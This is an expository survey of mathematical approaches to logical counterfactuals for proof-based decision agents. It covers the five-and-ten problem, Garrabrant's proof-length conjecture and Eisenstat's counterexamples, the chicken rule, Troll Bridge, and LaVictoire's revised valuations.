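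Different provers can prove the same facts in different orders, and in the five-and-ten problem this can reverse the dependence between the agent's choice and its payoff. Suppose that the agent takes the $10. One prover works through the code of A(), proves that A() returns 10, and uses this to prove that U() returns 10. Another prover copies the code of A() into U() and simplifies the result. It proves that U() returns 10 without first proving "A() = 10" as a separate line, then derives "A() = 10" from the fact that U() returns 10 only when A() does. In the second prover's graph, the choice depends on the payoff, so intervening to make the agent take the $5 would leave the payoff at 10.

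The researcher Sam Eisenstat doubts that logical facts have an objective order in time. It seems absurd to Eisenstat that there should be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. A graph of first proofs need not order these two, since neither has to appear in the proof of the other. The choice and the payoff do need an order, and that order depends on how the prover is written.

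General laws are also a problem for this ordering. A prover usually derives particular cases from a law, so the law comes first, and supposing that one case fails leaves the law true. The commenter who proposed the graph wanted a general statement to become false when we suppose a counterexample to it.

### When the false assumption meets the old proof

The graph of first proofs contains only statements the prover can prove. It omits true statements that PA cannot prove, such as "PA is consistent", as well as false statements. So it can limit which theorems a supposition may change, but it cannot determine what would hold instead.

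The natural way to find out what would follow from a false statement is to give it to the prover as an extra axiom. For the five-and-ten problem, the extra axiom is "A() = 5". The prover can then derive the desired result, that U() returns 5. But it can also still derive "A() = 10" from the code of A(), which gives 5 = 10 and, by the principle of explosion, every other statement. The commenter saw this problem and asked whether one could force the new run to follow a route like the original's. No one replied with a way to do it.

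*Sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals* describes the problem for a graph with an arrow for every valid inference. Its author suspects that this graph contains loops. Supposing that 2 + 2 = 5 would change the result of nearly every addition, because one can rewrite other sums to contain 2 + 2. Arithmetic would then need different axioms to stay consistent, because adding 2 + 2 = 5 to the existing ones would lead to explosion, where every statement can be proved.

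As a remedy, the *Sketch* replaces the graph of mathematics with a graph of what a particular agent explicitly knows. The agent may suppose a statement only while it does not know that the statement is false. For example, an agent that has not factorised 3871 can suppose that it is prime and infer that 11,613, which is 3 × 3871, is not prime. If the agent later finds that 3871 = 7 × 7 × 79, it removes the supposition from its graph, along with whatever rested only on it. "11,613 is not prime" can stay, because the agent can also infer it from the fact that 3 divides 11,613. This method handles a fact with two grounds better than flipping does.

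The drawback is that a counterfactual becomes invalid as soon as the agent learns that its premise is false. Soares and Fallenstein's counterfactual about P and NP, however, still seems right after a proof that its premise is false. Eisenstat objects to tying the order to an agent's knowledge because, in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, the agent has to reason about alternatives to things it already knows. An agent that works out its own choice early would be in the same position, and under the *Sketch* it would not be allowed to consider any other choice.

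### Cutting every route to a conclusion

To stop the prover from deriving a denied fact again, one could try to block the derivation. Removing the fact φ itself is not enough, because a proof that used φ can instead use "not not φ", "φ and φ", or any of endless other rewritings. One needs to find all the derivations of a conclusion and block them together.

Donald Hobson, another contributor to these forums, had reformulated logic in a way that makes the routes easier to see. Each of his rules replaces an expression with an equivalent one. For instance, one can swap "φ" with "not not φ", "φ and ψ" with "ψ and φ", or "φ or not φ" with ⊤, a symbol for a statement that is always true. Each statement is a node in an infinite graph, and an edge joins two statements when a single replacement turns one into the other. A proof is a walk from ⊤ to the statement proved.

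This removes the problem of several premises. Where an ordinary proof would use φ and "if φ then ψ" on separate lines, the walk carries them as one long statement:

1. Start with "φ, and (not φ or ψ)", since "not φ or ψ" is another way to write "if φ then ψ".
2. Distribute the "and" to get "(φ and not φ), or (φ and ψ)".
3. Drop the contradiction "φ and not φ", which leaves "φ and ψ".

The walk continues in this way, keeping all the lines it has reached. At the end it copies the conclusion and undoes its earlier steps until only that copy is left. Hobson showed that such walks reach every tautology provable in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not".

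However, the graph's edges have no direction, so the graph alone does not put either of two connected statements first. The number of steps between statements also depends on notation. Hobson gives a small theory of the whole numbers whose basic steps are +1 and −1, and another whose basic steps are +2, −3 and +5. Each translates exactly into the other, but the single step +1 in the first becomes the three steps +2, +2 and −3 in the second. Hobson hoped to make the choice of notation less arbitrary by considering all equivalent theories and giving simpler ones more weight.

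A later proposal used this graph to define logical counterfactuals. To ask about a conclusion e, one first chooses a cut set, a set of statements that every walk from ⊤ to e must pass through. The set must not contain e, and it must stop working if any of its members is left out. The statements that a walk can reach without entering the cut set form the near side. The method is then as follows:

1. For each member of the cut set, suppose either the member or its negation.
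2. Forbid every replacement that leads from the near side to a member of the cut set or to the negation of a member. The ban covers the same replacement, with the same values, everywhere in the graph.
3. Allow walks to pass directly between ⊤ and each supposed statement.
4. See what the walks can now reach. If they reach e and do not reach a contradiction, then e is a counterfactual consequence of the suppositions. If they reach "not e" instead, the consequence is "not e".

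The ban in the second step is meant to stop the old proofs from returning, and the suppositions replace them. The cut also restores some direction to the graph by separating the near side from what lies beyond, which is why rules with one premise are useful here. A reader of the proposal suggested allowing several premises and representing each inference as an edge joining more than two nodes. The reply was that an inference could then combine a supposed statement with an old theorem from the near side, and the separation might fail.

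The proposal covers sets of statements but does not extend to single statements. An agent wants to know what follows from "A() = 5", but the method requires a cut set and a truth value for each of its members. A cut set for "30 is composite" could include "2 divides 30", "3 divides 30" and "5 divides 30". Someone who supposes only that 2 does not divide 30 still has to decide whether to deny the other two. There are also many possible cut sets, some near the conclusion and others near the axioms. The hope was to narrow the choices, perhaps using the context in which someone asks the question, and then prove that all the remaining choices give the same answer, but the work got no further.

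### If one problem were decidable

Mathematicians already use one kind of logical counterfactual with agreed rules. A problem is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer to each of its questions in a finite time. Three famous problems are undecidable:

- **The validity problem:** which sentences of predicate logic (the logic of "all" and "some") are logically valid?
- **The halting problem:** which computer programs eventually stop?
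- **Arithmetical truth:** which sentences of arithmetic are true?

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, points out that specialists accept "if the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be too" but reject the claim that arithmetical truth would then be decidable as well. On the standard philosophical account, both conditionals are true because their shared premise is impossible.

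Computability theorists compare such problems using oracle machines. An oracle for a problem is an imaginary store of correct answers to every question the problem covers, and an oracle machine is a computer that can consult the store as it runs. One problem is reducible to another if a machine with an oracle for the second can decide the first. For example, whether a program stops is reducible to whether a sentence of predicate logic is valid, because the machine can construct a sentence that is valid exactly when the program stops and look it up in the oracle. A machine with an oracle for validity cannot decide arithmetical truth.

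Unlike provable implications, these counterfactuals can become false when a premise is added. If PA proves "if x then y", it also proves "if x and z, then y" for any z. But Jenny observes that if the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would still be undecidable, and that this conclusion fails if we also suppose that arithmetical truth is decidable.

Jenny also gives a model in which the false premise does not imply everything. Each "world" in the model is a collection of problems that count as decidable there. If a problem is in the collection, so is every problem reducible to it, and if two problems are in it, so is the problem that combines them. The actual world is the smallest collection and contains only the problems that really are decidable. Supposing that the validity problem is decidable means considering the smallest collection that includes it, which contains the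 halting problem but not arithmetical truth.

The resulting order is partial. Stephen Kleene and Emil Post proved in 1954 that some pairs of problems are not reducible in either direction. This is compatible with logical time, which also leaves some facts unordered. A more serious limitation is that many different problems are reducible to each other. For example, the validity problem is also reducible to the halting problem, because one can write a program that searches for a proof of a given sentence and halts if it finds one. An oracle for halting then shows whether the search will succeed. So if either problem were decidable, the other would be too.

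Both suppositions lead to the same world in Jenny's model, so they do not form the kind of cycle that Garrabrant's theorem rules out. But neither problem comes before the other. Relative computability orders groups of mutually reducible problems, called Turing degrees, but does not order the problems within a group.

Ordering problems by relative computability puts all the decidable ones in a single group at the bottom. An agent's choice and its payoff would both be in that group, since both can be found by running programs that stop. A question with a single answer, such as what A() returns, is decidable by a program that just prints the answer. Relative computability therefore cannot put the choice before the payoff.

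The comparison with oracles also suggests why these counterfactuals are well behaved. An oracle's answers are all true, so consulting it adds information without contradicting anything, whereas "A() = 5" contradicts what anyone can find by running A(). Jenny considers reading the counterfactuals as claims about what one could work out from such information. She agrees that this reading gives the right verdicts, but argues that the field's textbooks don't introduce the idea this way. Either way, the model only has to track which problems are decidable, while a model of the five-and-ten problem would have to include the agent's code.

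### Putting the decision first

Eisenstat knew of only one proposal that both defined a causal network of logical facts and worked on some easy examples, and it is almost too simple. The proposal is to list the facts in any order that begins with the agent's decision and draw an arrow from each fact to every later one. The graph has no loops because all the arrows run down the list. Every other fact is downstream of the decision, so intervening on the decision may change any of them.

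The list leaves out what the changes are. Eisenstat notes that such a network needs a full table of counterfactuals at each node, which is more information than an order provides. In this case, provable consequences of the action can fill in the table. From the code of U(), one can prove that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 10. According to Eisenstat, the graph works in every case where proof-based agents work.

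It does so by assuming that whatever provably follows from the agent's action is an effect of that action. The agent's reasons for its choice then also come after the choice, so the graph allows backward inferences that an intervention should block, such as inferring that the sixth option is worth at least 7 because the agent takes it. In *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, Eisenstat had also constructed a case where treating provable consequences as effects gives the wrong payoff for the action the agent does not take.

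## Ordering facts by proof length: the 2015 conjecture and its counterexample

Eisenstat built that case to refute a conjecture from the May 2015 workshop on decision theory, where Garrabrant proposed comparing the lengths of proofs. According to the conjecture, a sentence ψ is a correct counterfactual consequence of a sentence φ if the shortest proof of "if φ then ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if φ then not ψ". When PA can refute φ, it proves both conditionals, so the conjecture uses proof length rather than provability alone to distinguish them.

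Most people at the workshop thought the conjecture could not be right, until they looked for a counterexample and kept failing to find one. They began to call it the "Trolljecture".

### Three terms without definitions

Garrabrant deliberately left the conjecture informal in three places. The first is the notion of a correct counterfactual consequence (Garrabrant's word is "legitimate"). Defining it would solve many open problems in decision theory, so Garrabrant gave examples and relied on the reader's intuition. One example concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values makes a certain kind of logical formula true. Every problem in NP translates into 3SAT, so a fast algorithm for 3SAT would show that P equals NP. "P = NP" is therefore a correct consequence of "3SAT is in P", and "P ≠ NP" is not, whether or not P equals NP. In the other example, Newcomb's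 problem, "the box is empty" is a correct consequence of "I take both boxes", even for someone who takes only one.

"Much shorter" is also undefined. One could choose a computable function f and require the second proof to be longer than f(n), where n is the length of the first. But if the conjecture claimed only that some f works, no single pair of sentences could refute it, since a defender could always choose a faster-growing f. Garrabrant suggested reading "much shorter" as "half as long" until someone found a counterexample.

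The third gap is that the conjecture doesn't specify a proof system, without which "the length of the shortest proof" has no exact meaning. Garrabrant wanted to exclude counterexamples in which PA does not prove "if φ then not ψ", but a stronger theory proves it in a few lines, and those lines are why people reject ψ as a consequence of φ. In such cases, comparing proofs in PA alone would be unfair to the conjecture.

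The conjecture gives a sufficient condition for a consequence to be correct, not a definition of correctness. If the two proofs have similar lengths, the conjecture does not apply. A correct consequence may also have no short proof.

### Why short proofs looked promising

In the five-and-ten problem, "if A() = 5 then U() = 5" follows from the code of U() in a line or two. A proof of "if A() = 5 then U() = 0" needs more than that code. The obvious way is to work through the code of A(), find that A() returns 10 and apply the principle of explosion, which takes as long as the agent's own reasoning. The proof by Löb's theorem can be much shorter, but it still has to describe how the agent searches for proofs, so it is longer than the proof from the code of U().

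*What a reduction of “could” could look like* had already pointed out that in Newcomb's problem the useful conditionals are easy theorems that one can derive without looking at the agent's code. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, pointed to the same proofs, which hold for any agent that always takes one box or both. In both problems, then, a proof that follows the real dependence of the payoff on the action is short, while a proof that relies on the premise being false has to reason about the agent's code.

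The idea of using proof length to tell the two apart dates back to at least 2011, when a commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested calling a conditional silly if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its premise or prove its conclusion outright. Slepnev replied that others had already proposed this, and that someone could defeat it by tampering with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee of good behavior would then depend on the exact order in which the system lists its proofs, and nobody knew how to reason about that formally.

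In the discussion under *A model of UDT without proof limits*, one participant observed that if two proofs give different payoffs for the same action and have lengths L and L + 10, the shorter one is hardly more natural than the longer one. Garrabrant's conjecture avoids this problem because it applies only when the difference in length is large.

*An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior* gives an informal reason to expect short proofs to track counterfactuals. It considers a procedure that samples sentences at random, accepts them one by one, and tends to accept true ones. If φ and ψ are complicated but "if φ then ψ" has a simple proof, the procedure will probably accept the axioms needed for the proof before it reaches ψ. If it has also accepted φ, it must then accept ψ. This makes ψ probable given φ but gives no reason to think φ is probable given ψ, so the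 argument seems to supply the direction that ordinary implication lacks.

### Eisenstat's two programs

Eisenstat found a counterexample within days and then simplified it in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*. The environment and the agent are as follows:

```
def U():
    if A() == 2: return 5
    return 10 if PA is consistent else 0

def A():
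    found = PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10"
    return 1 if found else 2
```

These programs are definitions, or code for a machine with a halting oracle. No ordinary computer can run them, because checking that PA is consistent means checking infinitely many proofs. Action 2 gives the agent 5 in every case. Action 1 gives it 10 if PA is consistent, which it is, so the natural answer to "what if the agent took action 1?" is that it would get 10. However, PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0".

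To see why, let T be the theory that consists of PA and one extra axiom, "A() = 1 and U() is not 0". The argument shows that T proves its own consistency. Working in T:

1. The agent takes action 1 and the payoff is not 0. By the code of U(), PA is consistent.
2. By the code of A(), the agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds. So PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10".
3. When PA proves something, PA can also verify that it does. So PA proves that the search succeeds, and therefore that A() = 1.
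4. From lines 2 and 3, PA proves that A() = 1 and U() = 10. So PA already proves T's extra axiom.
5. T therefore proves nothing that PA does not prove. PA is consistent by line 1, so T is consistent.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to T as well as to PA, so T could not prove its own consistency if it were consistent. T does prove its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the statement that T adds to it, "A() = 1 and U() is not 0". This means PA proves that if A() = 1, then U() = 0.

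PA does not prove the opposite statement, "if A() = 1 then U() is not 0". If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including the one that the agent searches for, so the agent would take action 1 and get 0. PA can prove this, so if it also proved the opposite statement, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. If its search succeeded, PA would prove that A() = 1, that the payoff is 10, and that the payoff is 0.

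Only one of the two opposite conditionals has a proof, so under the conjecture a payoff of 0 is a correct consequence of taking action 1. The code of U() allows a payoff of 0 only if PA is inconsistent, so the inconsistency of PA becomes a consequence of the action too. Eisenstat doesn't insist that the right answer is 10, since one might prefer to divide one's belief between 10 and 0. But it would still be surprising if the correct account of counterfactuals gave the less plausible answer with certainty.

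### When both proofs exist

Eisenstat also lets the agent search only for proofs of length n or less. This answers a possible objection that comparing a proof with no proof at all is not a comparison of lengths. The argument above still works, and the proof of "if A() = 1 then U() = 0" has a length of order log n, because n appears in it only as a number in the agent's code, and writing a number takes about as many symbols as it has digits.

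This time PA also proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10". Running the agent shows that its search fails and it returns 2, so the premise is false and the conditional is true. But every proof of this conditional is longer than n. If a shorter one existed, the agent would find it and take action 1, and PA would again prove two different payoffs. With n at a million, the misleading proof has to handle a seven-digit number, while the other proof is more than a million symbols long. The gap easily meets Garrabrant's "half" threshold, and it grows with n.

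The long proof is no better as a guide to counterfactuals, because it reaches "U() = 10" only by refuting the premise.

The one remaining defence of the conjecture uses Garrabrant's third informal term. If we add "PA is consistent" to PA as an axiom, then "if A() = 1 then U() = 10" follows at once from the code of U(). This short proof in a stronger theory is arguably why people expect the answer to be 10, so the example looks like the kind that Garrabrant wanted to exclude. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* bases a revised conjecture on this defence. But the defence is weak for the original conjecture, because Eisenstat's construction also works for theories stronger than PA. If we replace PA with the stronger theory in both programs, the same problem occurs for that theory.

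### From the action back to its cause

Eisenstat locates the fault in line 2 of the proof, which goes from the supposition that the agent takes action 1 to the conclusion that its proof search succeeded. This inference is logically valid, but it runs from an effect to its cause, because the search causes the action. An intervention cuts the link between the action and whatever normally produces it. If we set A() to 1 by hand inside U(), we learn nothing about what PA proves, just as setting the flame by hand told us nothing about the knob. PA is still consistent, and U() returns 10.

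The conjecture cannot make this cut, because a proof can be short whether it runs along the arrows or against them. Even in the five-and-ten problem, the backward conditional "if U() = 5 then A() = 5" has a short proof, while a proof of "if U() = 5 then A() = 10" has to go through the agent, so the conjecture makes the choice a consequence of the payoff. Eisenstat's example is more serious because the backward step leads to a wrong payoff for an action, and an agent needs to get those payoffs right.

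Some people at the workshop had considered defining counterfactuals relative to a state of knowledge, which suggests a reply. We know that PA is consistent however the agent acts, but PA does not prove this, so to an agent that reasons in PA, its own action might determine whether PA is consistent. One commenter, who mostly did not believe this, imagined the agent thinking that by freely choosing this action, it would cause arithmetic to be inconsistent and so get nothing.

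Eisenstat's answer is that an agent that does not know whether PA is consistent should have no definite view about what action 1 would yield. Instead, PA proves that it would yield 0, as though the agent controlled the consistency of arithmetic, though nothing in the problem suggests a mechanism for such control. Eisenstat's answer seems right on a careful reading of the code, since U() depends on whether PA is consistent and cannot change it.

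### The chicken rule

The agent in Eisenstat's first version of the counterexample also followed the "chicken rule", which researchers had introduced to block spurious proofs. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, the rule makes the agent take that action immediately. Nesov worked out the rule in 2011, and its name comes from the phrase "playing chicken with the universe".

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* shows how the chicken rule works in Newcomb's problem. Suppose PA proved the spurious claim that taking one box brings 42. PA also proves, from the environment's code, that taking one box brings 1,000,000, so it would prove that the agent does not take one box. The chicken rule would then make the agent take one box, and PA would have proved something false. Since everything PA proves is true, there is no such spurious proof. The rule prevents it without the agent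 ever having to act on the rule.

Checking every proof requires an oracle, but Nesov described a version that needs only a finite search. If the intended proofs have length L or less, combining one of them with a spurious proof of similar length refutes an action in little more than 2L steps, so the agent needs to look for refutations only up to about that length. *A model of UDT without proof limits* handles the case where nobody knows L in advance. The agent takes the first proofs it finds, notes the length L of the longest, and looks for refutations of its actions up to a length such as 10^L. This creates the large gap in length the agent needs, provided the intended proofs are not exponentially longer than the spurious ones.

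In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen studied simple proof-based agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, and concluded that the playing-chicken rule is the only way to guarantee that they act optimally.

Fallenstein had nevertheless found a problem in which the chicken rule makes an agent choose the worse action, and pointed to it when Eisenstat's counterexample appeared. In this problem, action 2 gives 5. Action 1 gives 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it gives 0. If PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, the agent does not take it, so any agent that does take action 1 gets 10. But an agent that reasons in PA and follows the chicken rule takes action 2 and gets 5.

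Let Q be the sentence "if A() = 1 then U() = 0", and suppose that PA proves Q. If the agent still takes action 1, it may be following the chicken rule, in which case PA has proved that it does not take action 1. The only other possibility is that it has found a proof that action 1 gives at least 5, since it can always prove that action 2 gives 5. That proof conflicts with Q, so PA again proves that the agent does not take action 1. The payoff is 0 in both cases, so Q is true if PA proves it. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem PA proves Q. The agent therefore concludes that action 1 gives 0.

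Fallenstein explains the failure in terms of models. A model of PA is a mathematical structure in which all of PA's axioms hold, and PA proves exactly those statements that are true in every model. Some models contain extra, infinitely large numbers, and some of these numbers encode "proofs" of false statements. In effect, the agent evaluates an action by considering every model in which it takes that action. The chicken rule guarantees that there is at least one. But if the agent does not really take the action, then each of these models contains a "proof" that it doesn't, and the agent takes the action there because of the rule. When the agent supposes that it takes action 1, it is therefore also supposing that its own logic has proved a false statement.

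The agent gets no warning of this. Fallenstein contrasts this with a problem that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise. In that problem, PA proves no payoff for either action, so the agent at least shows that it lacks the information to decide. In Fallenstein's own problem, PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, and the agent's choice even counts as optimal by a criterion Fallenstein had proposed earlier.

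### Troll Bridge

The best-known problem of this form is Troll Bridge, which Demski described in *Troll Bridge*, crediting the results to Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, this means that the agent's logic, PA, is inconsistent. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 for crossing and being blown up, and 0 for wading through the stream instead. Eisenstat's counterexample uses the same environment with different numbers.

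The agent looks for proofs of what each action brings and takes the action with the highest proved payoff. It crosses if it proves that crossing brings 10, and stays off the bridge if it finds nothing better than 0. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10", and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. By its code, the agent must have found a proof that crossing brings some other payoff.
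3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. By explosion, PA also proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is 10". PA can verify that it proves this, and the agent's code makes it cross when it finds such a proof. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.

So if PA proves that crossing brings −10, then crossing does bring −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing brings −10, so the agent doesn't cross, even though the bridge would have held.

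The decision not to cross is understandable, because crossing is safe only if PA is consistent, and an agent that acts only on proofs in PA cannot establish that. Demski objects to the reasoning, because the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but is certain of disaster.

An agent that weighs probabilities also makes the wrong decision. Suppose it is certain of whatever it can prove. If it gives an action a probability of zero, it takes that action, which is another form of the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff and stays put if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. Now suppose that the agent can prove that crossing brings −10, and that it crosses. Crossing looked worse than staying, so only the zero-probability rule can have made it cross, and the bridge blows up.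 Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing brings −10. Even if an explosion took away only a millionth of a point, the agent would still give up the 10 points, because it is certain of the explosion and doesn't treat it as a risk.

Experience does not necessarily help. Demski says, without giving the proof, that an agent whose beliefs come from a logical inductor might cross safely many times, then discover the argument and never cross again. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements and improves them as it computes longer. In this version, the agent sometimes acts at random to learn, and the troll also punishes random crossings.

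Some readers of *Troll Bridge* found the agent's reasoning sane. They argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent and should not cross. Demski accepted that this is not obviously foolish for an agent that acts only on proofs, but compared it with a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces mate in four. The player reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, that a bad player would bungle the mate, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. When questioned, Demski conceded that a bad move can be good evidence of further bad moves. He still objected to circular reasoning in which the move looks bad only because of the mistakes that are supposed to follow from its being bad. Demski thinks the probabilistic agent clearly reasons this way, since it could have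 crossed as a calculated risk.

Another reader argued, consistent with Eisenstat's diagnosis, that the agent's conditionals are correct for an observer but wrong for the agent to use in deciding whether to step onto the bridge. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. Demski agreed, and the post makes a similar point by comparing Troll Bridge with the medical condition that causes both smoking and cancer. Inconsistency would cause both the crossing and the explosion, and the agent avoids crossing as if that could prevent the inconsistency. An agent that reasons by proof treats its action like an observation, adding it to what it knows and seeing what follows.

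The result also depends on details of the agent. One commenter noticed that the proof fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no useful proof. Demski replied that the troll can be changed so that it also punishes crossing by default. The new agent no longer reasons as if it controlled the consistency of PA, but it still concludes that crossing is bad through the same circular reasoning. Some defenders of proof-based agents accept the original conclusion and hold that the agent does control whether PA is consistent. Demski thinks the whole argument depends on this point, and still called the problem "real and concerning" in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), which defends a subjective theory of counterfactuals.

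According to Demski, proof-length counterfactuals essentially generalize the chicken rule, and Eisenstat originally meant the troll bridge problem for them. Both methods are designed to keep the refutation of an action out of the agent's reasoning about that action, but the agent can still reason backward from the action to a failure of its logic. Giving up the chicken rule would not be a solution, because the spurious proofs it blocks are much more common than troll bridges.

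## Attempts to repair the proof-length order

Eisenstat's counterexample disproved Garrabrant's conjecture, but another use of proof length might still have worked. Patrick LaVictoire discussed this with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, and then proposed a revised conjecture in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*. The revision replaces "much shorter" with a number and allows axioms stronger than PA.

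### A number from two proof lengths

First choose a set of axioms. The distance to a statement is the length of its shortest proof from those axioms, or infinity if it has no proof. The valuation of a statement ψ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the distances to ψ and to its negation:

valuation of ψ = distance to "not ψ" ÷ (distance to ψ + distance to "not ψ")

If the shortest proof of ψ has 100 lines and the shortest proof of "not ψ" has 900, then ψ has a valuation of 900/1,000, or 0.9, and "not ψ" has a valuation of 0.1. The two valuations always add up to 1. Garrabrant's provisional threshold, at which one proof is half as long as the other, corresponds to a valuation of 2/3.

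If the axioms prove ψ but not its negation, the valuation of ψ is 1. If they prove neither, the formula for the valuation is undefined, but one can limit the search to proofs of some maximum length and treat both distances as equal, which gives 0.5. LaVictoire was more interested in axioms that contradict each other. For example, adding "A() = 5" to PA when the agent takes the $10 makes the axioms contradictory, so they prove every statement. The valuation can still separate statements with short proofs from those whose proofs need the contradiction.

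How well it separates them depends on the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction. If that proof has 10 lines and the principle of explosion adds one more, then every statement has a proof of at most 11 lines, and no valuation can exceed 11/12. LaVictoire thought this might be an advantage. A mathematician can say a good deal about what would hold if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because its proof is very long, but very little about what would hold if something obvious were false. However, the valuation does not reflect the history of set theory. Before Russell's paradox, mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently from axioms that lead to a contradiction within a few lines, but the valuation counts the shortest proof that exists, even if nobody has noticed it.

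LaVictoire found that valuations behave approximately like probabilities when one of the statements involved, or its negation, has a proof much shorter than the proof of a contradiction, but may not otherwise. Suppose φ and ψ are unrelated to each other and to the contradiction. The quickest way to prove or refute either is to derive the contradiction and use explosion, so both have a valuation of about 0.5. The same is true of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ". If valuations were probabilities, those of the last two statements would add up to the valuation of φ, but they add up to about 1.

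### Adding the consistency of PA

In Eisenstat's two programs, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. PA proves the misleading conditional "if A() = 1 then U() = 0". Adding "A() = 1" as an axiom instead of using it as a premise makes little difference, because a proof of ψ from φ converts easily into a proof of "if φ then ψ". LaVictoire gets a different answer by adding the axiom "PA is consistent".

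With this axiom and "A() = 1", a payoff of 10 can be proved from the code of U() in a few lines. The axioms also lead to a contradiction, since PA proves that the agent takes action 1 only if PA is inconsistent. A payoff of 0 can therefore be proved too, but the proof LaVictoire could see uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and is much longer. So the valuation is near 1 for a payoff of 10 and near 0 for a payoff of 0. LaVictoire acknowledged that a shorter proof might exist, and thought that the same reasoning would handle Fallenstein's problem with the chicken rule.

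The result depends on which truths we list as axioms. Adding Gödel's theorem to the list doesn't let us prove anything new, because PA already proves it, but it makes the longer of the two proofs much shorter and moves the valuations toward 0.5.

The revised conjecture covers "modal" agents and environments, whose behavior depends only on what certain theories prove, so provability logic can describe them. It uses a series of increasingly strong theories, starting with PA. Far enough along the series, the theories settle what such programs do, and the conjecture is that the correct payoff for an action is then the one with a high valuation. The conjecture concerns an observer's counterfactuals. An agent that chose by comparing proof lengths would not itself be modal, and LaVictoire made no claim about what it would do.

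### A digit that no action can change

Eisenstat refuted this version as well, and LaVictoire added a note to *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* saying that it fails. The counterexample uses a sentence X that is hard to evaluate. To see how it works, let X be a false claim about a digit of π, so far along that every refutation of X is extremely long:

```
def A():
    found = PA proves X
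    return 1 if found else 2

def U():
    if A() == 2: return 5
    return 10 if X is true else 0
```

X is false, so PA does not prove it, and the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. If the agent took action 1, it would get 0, since the digit is the same whatever it does.

If we add the axiom "if PA proves X, then X is true" to PA and assume that A() = 1, the code of A() implies that PA proves X. The added axiom then implies that X is true, so U() returns 10. This proof takes only a few lines, while a proof that the payoff is not 10 has to refute X. The valuation of a payoff of 10 is therefore close to 1, although it should be 0.

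The fault is the same as in the first counterexample. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* traced it to an inference from the action back to the proof search that causes it. Trusting PA made the misleading proof longer than the good one in that case, but it makes the misleading proof short here because X follows from "PA proves X" in one step.

One commenter first doubted that this was a counterexample. A payoff of 10 seemed to follow clearly from the axioms, and the commenter saw nothing wrong with having no counterfactual in which the agent takes action 1 and X is false. The commenter then recognized the backward inference that had defeated the original conjecture and looked for a way to avoid it. One could replace every copy of the agent's code inside U() with the action and run the result, but this would miss a program that is written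 differently but depends on the same mathematical facts. Getting from the agent's action to that program's action requires inferring something about those facts. The commenter therefore kept the revised conjecture as the best available candidate for objective counterfactuals.

In Newcomb's problem with agent2(), taking one box looks better because of the inference from agent()'s choice to a fact about its score, and from that fact to agent2()'s choice. The inference from action 1 to a proof of X, and from that proof to X, has the same form. Most people who accept the first inference would reject the second, and the lengths of the proofs do not explain why.

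Eisenstat later said the second counterexample was nothing deep, because it is easy to generate statements that are hard to evaluate. Other examples include large logical formulas where it is hard to tell whether any assignment of truth values makes them true. Any repair that treats easy facts as early and hard facts as late has to deal with such statements.

### Building theories at random

Garrabrant's approach from July 2015 does not measure proofs. It adapts the Demski prior, which assigns probabilities to logical statements by building theories at random: one samples sentences and keeps each one that does not contradict those already kept. To suppose φ, Garrabrant starts with a theory that contains only φ and repeats two steps:

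1. Sample a sentence at random, where a sentence that takes n bits to write has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ.
2. Keep the sentence if it is true and does not contradict the theory so far. Otherwise discard it.

The probability of ψ given φ is the chance that the theory eventually implies ψ. The only requirement on φ is that it does not contradict itself.

Each run ends in a complete and consistent theory. For any sentence, either it or its negation is true, and the true one eventually comes up. The procedure then keeps it unless it contradicts the theory, in which case the theory already implies its negation. The resulting numbers are therefore ordinary probabilities, unlike LaVictoire's valuations.

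Garrabrant earlier described counterfactual worlds as sets of sentences, which forces sharp boundaries. For instance, a world might contain φ and ψ but not their conjunction. If a world instead assigns probabilities to sentences, those closely related to φ can follow the supposition, and more distant ones can gradually return to their actual truth values.

Short proofs matter here because the procedure tends to draw short sentences first. Each draw has about a one in a thousand chance of producing a particular 10-bit sentence, and about a one in a billion chance of producing a particular 30-bit sentence. The procedure is therefore likely to accept the axioms for a simple proof of "if φ then ψ" before it reaches a long ψ. Garrabrant hoped this would keep the advantages of proof length without depending on a proof system, since equivalent systems can give very different lengths. The probabilities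 still depend on the language, because notation determines which sentences are short.

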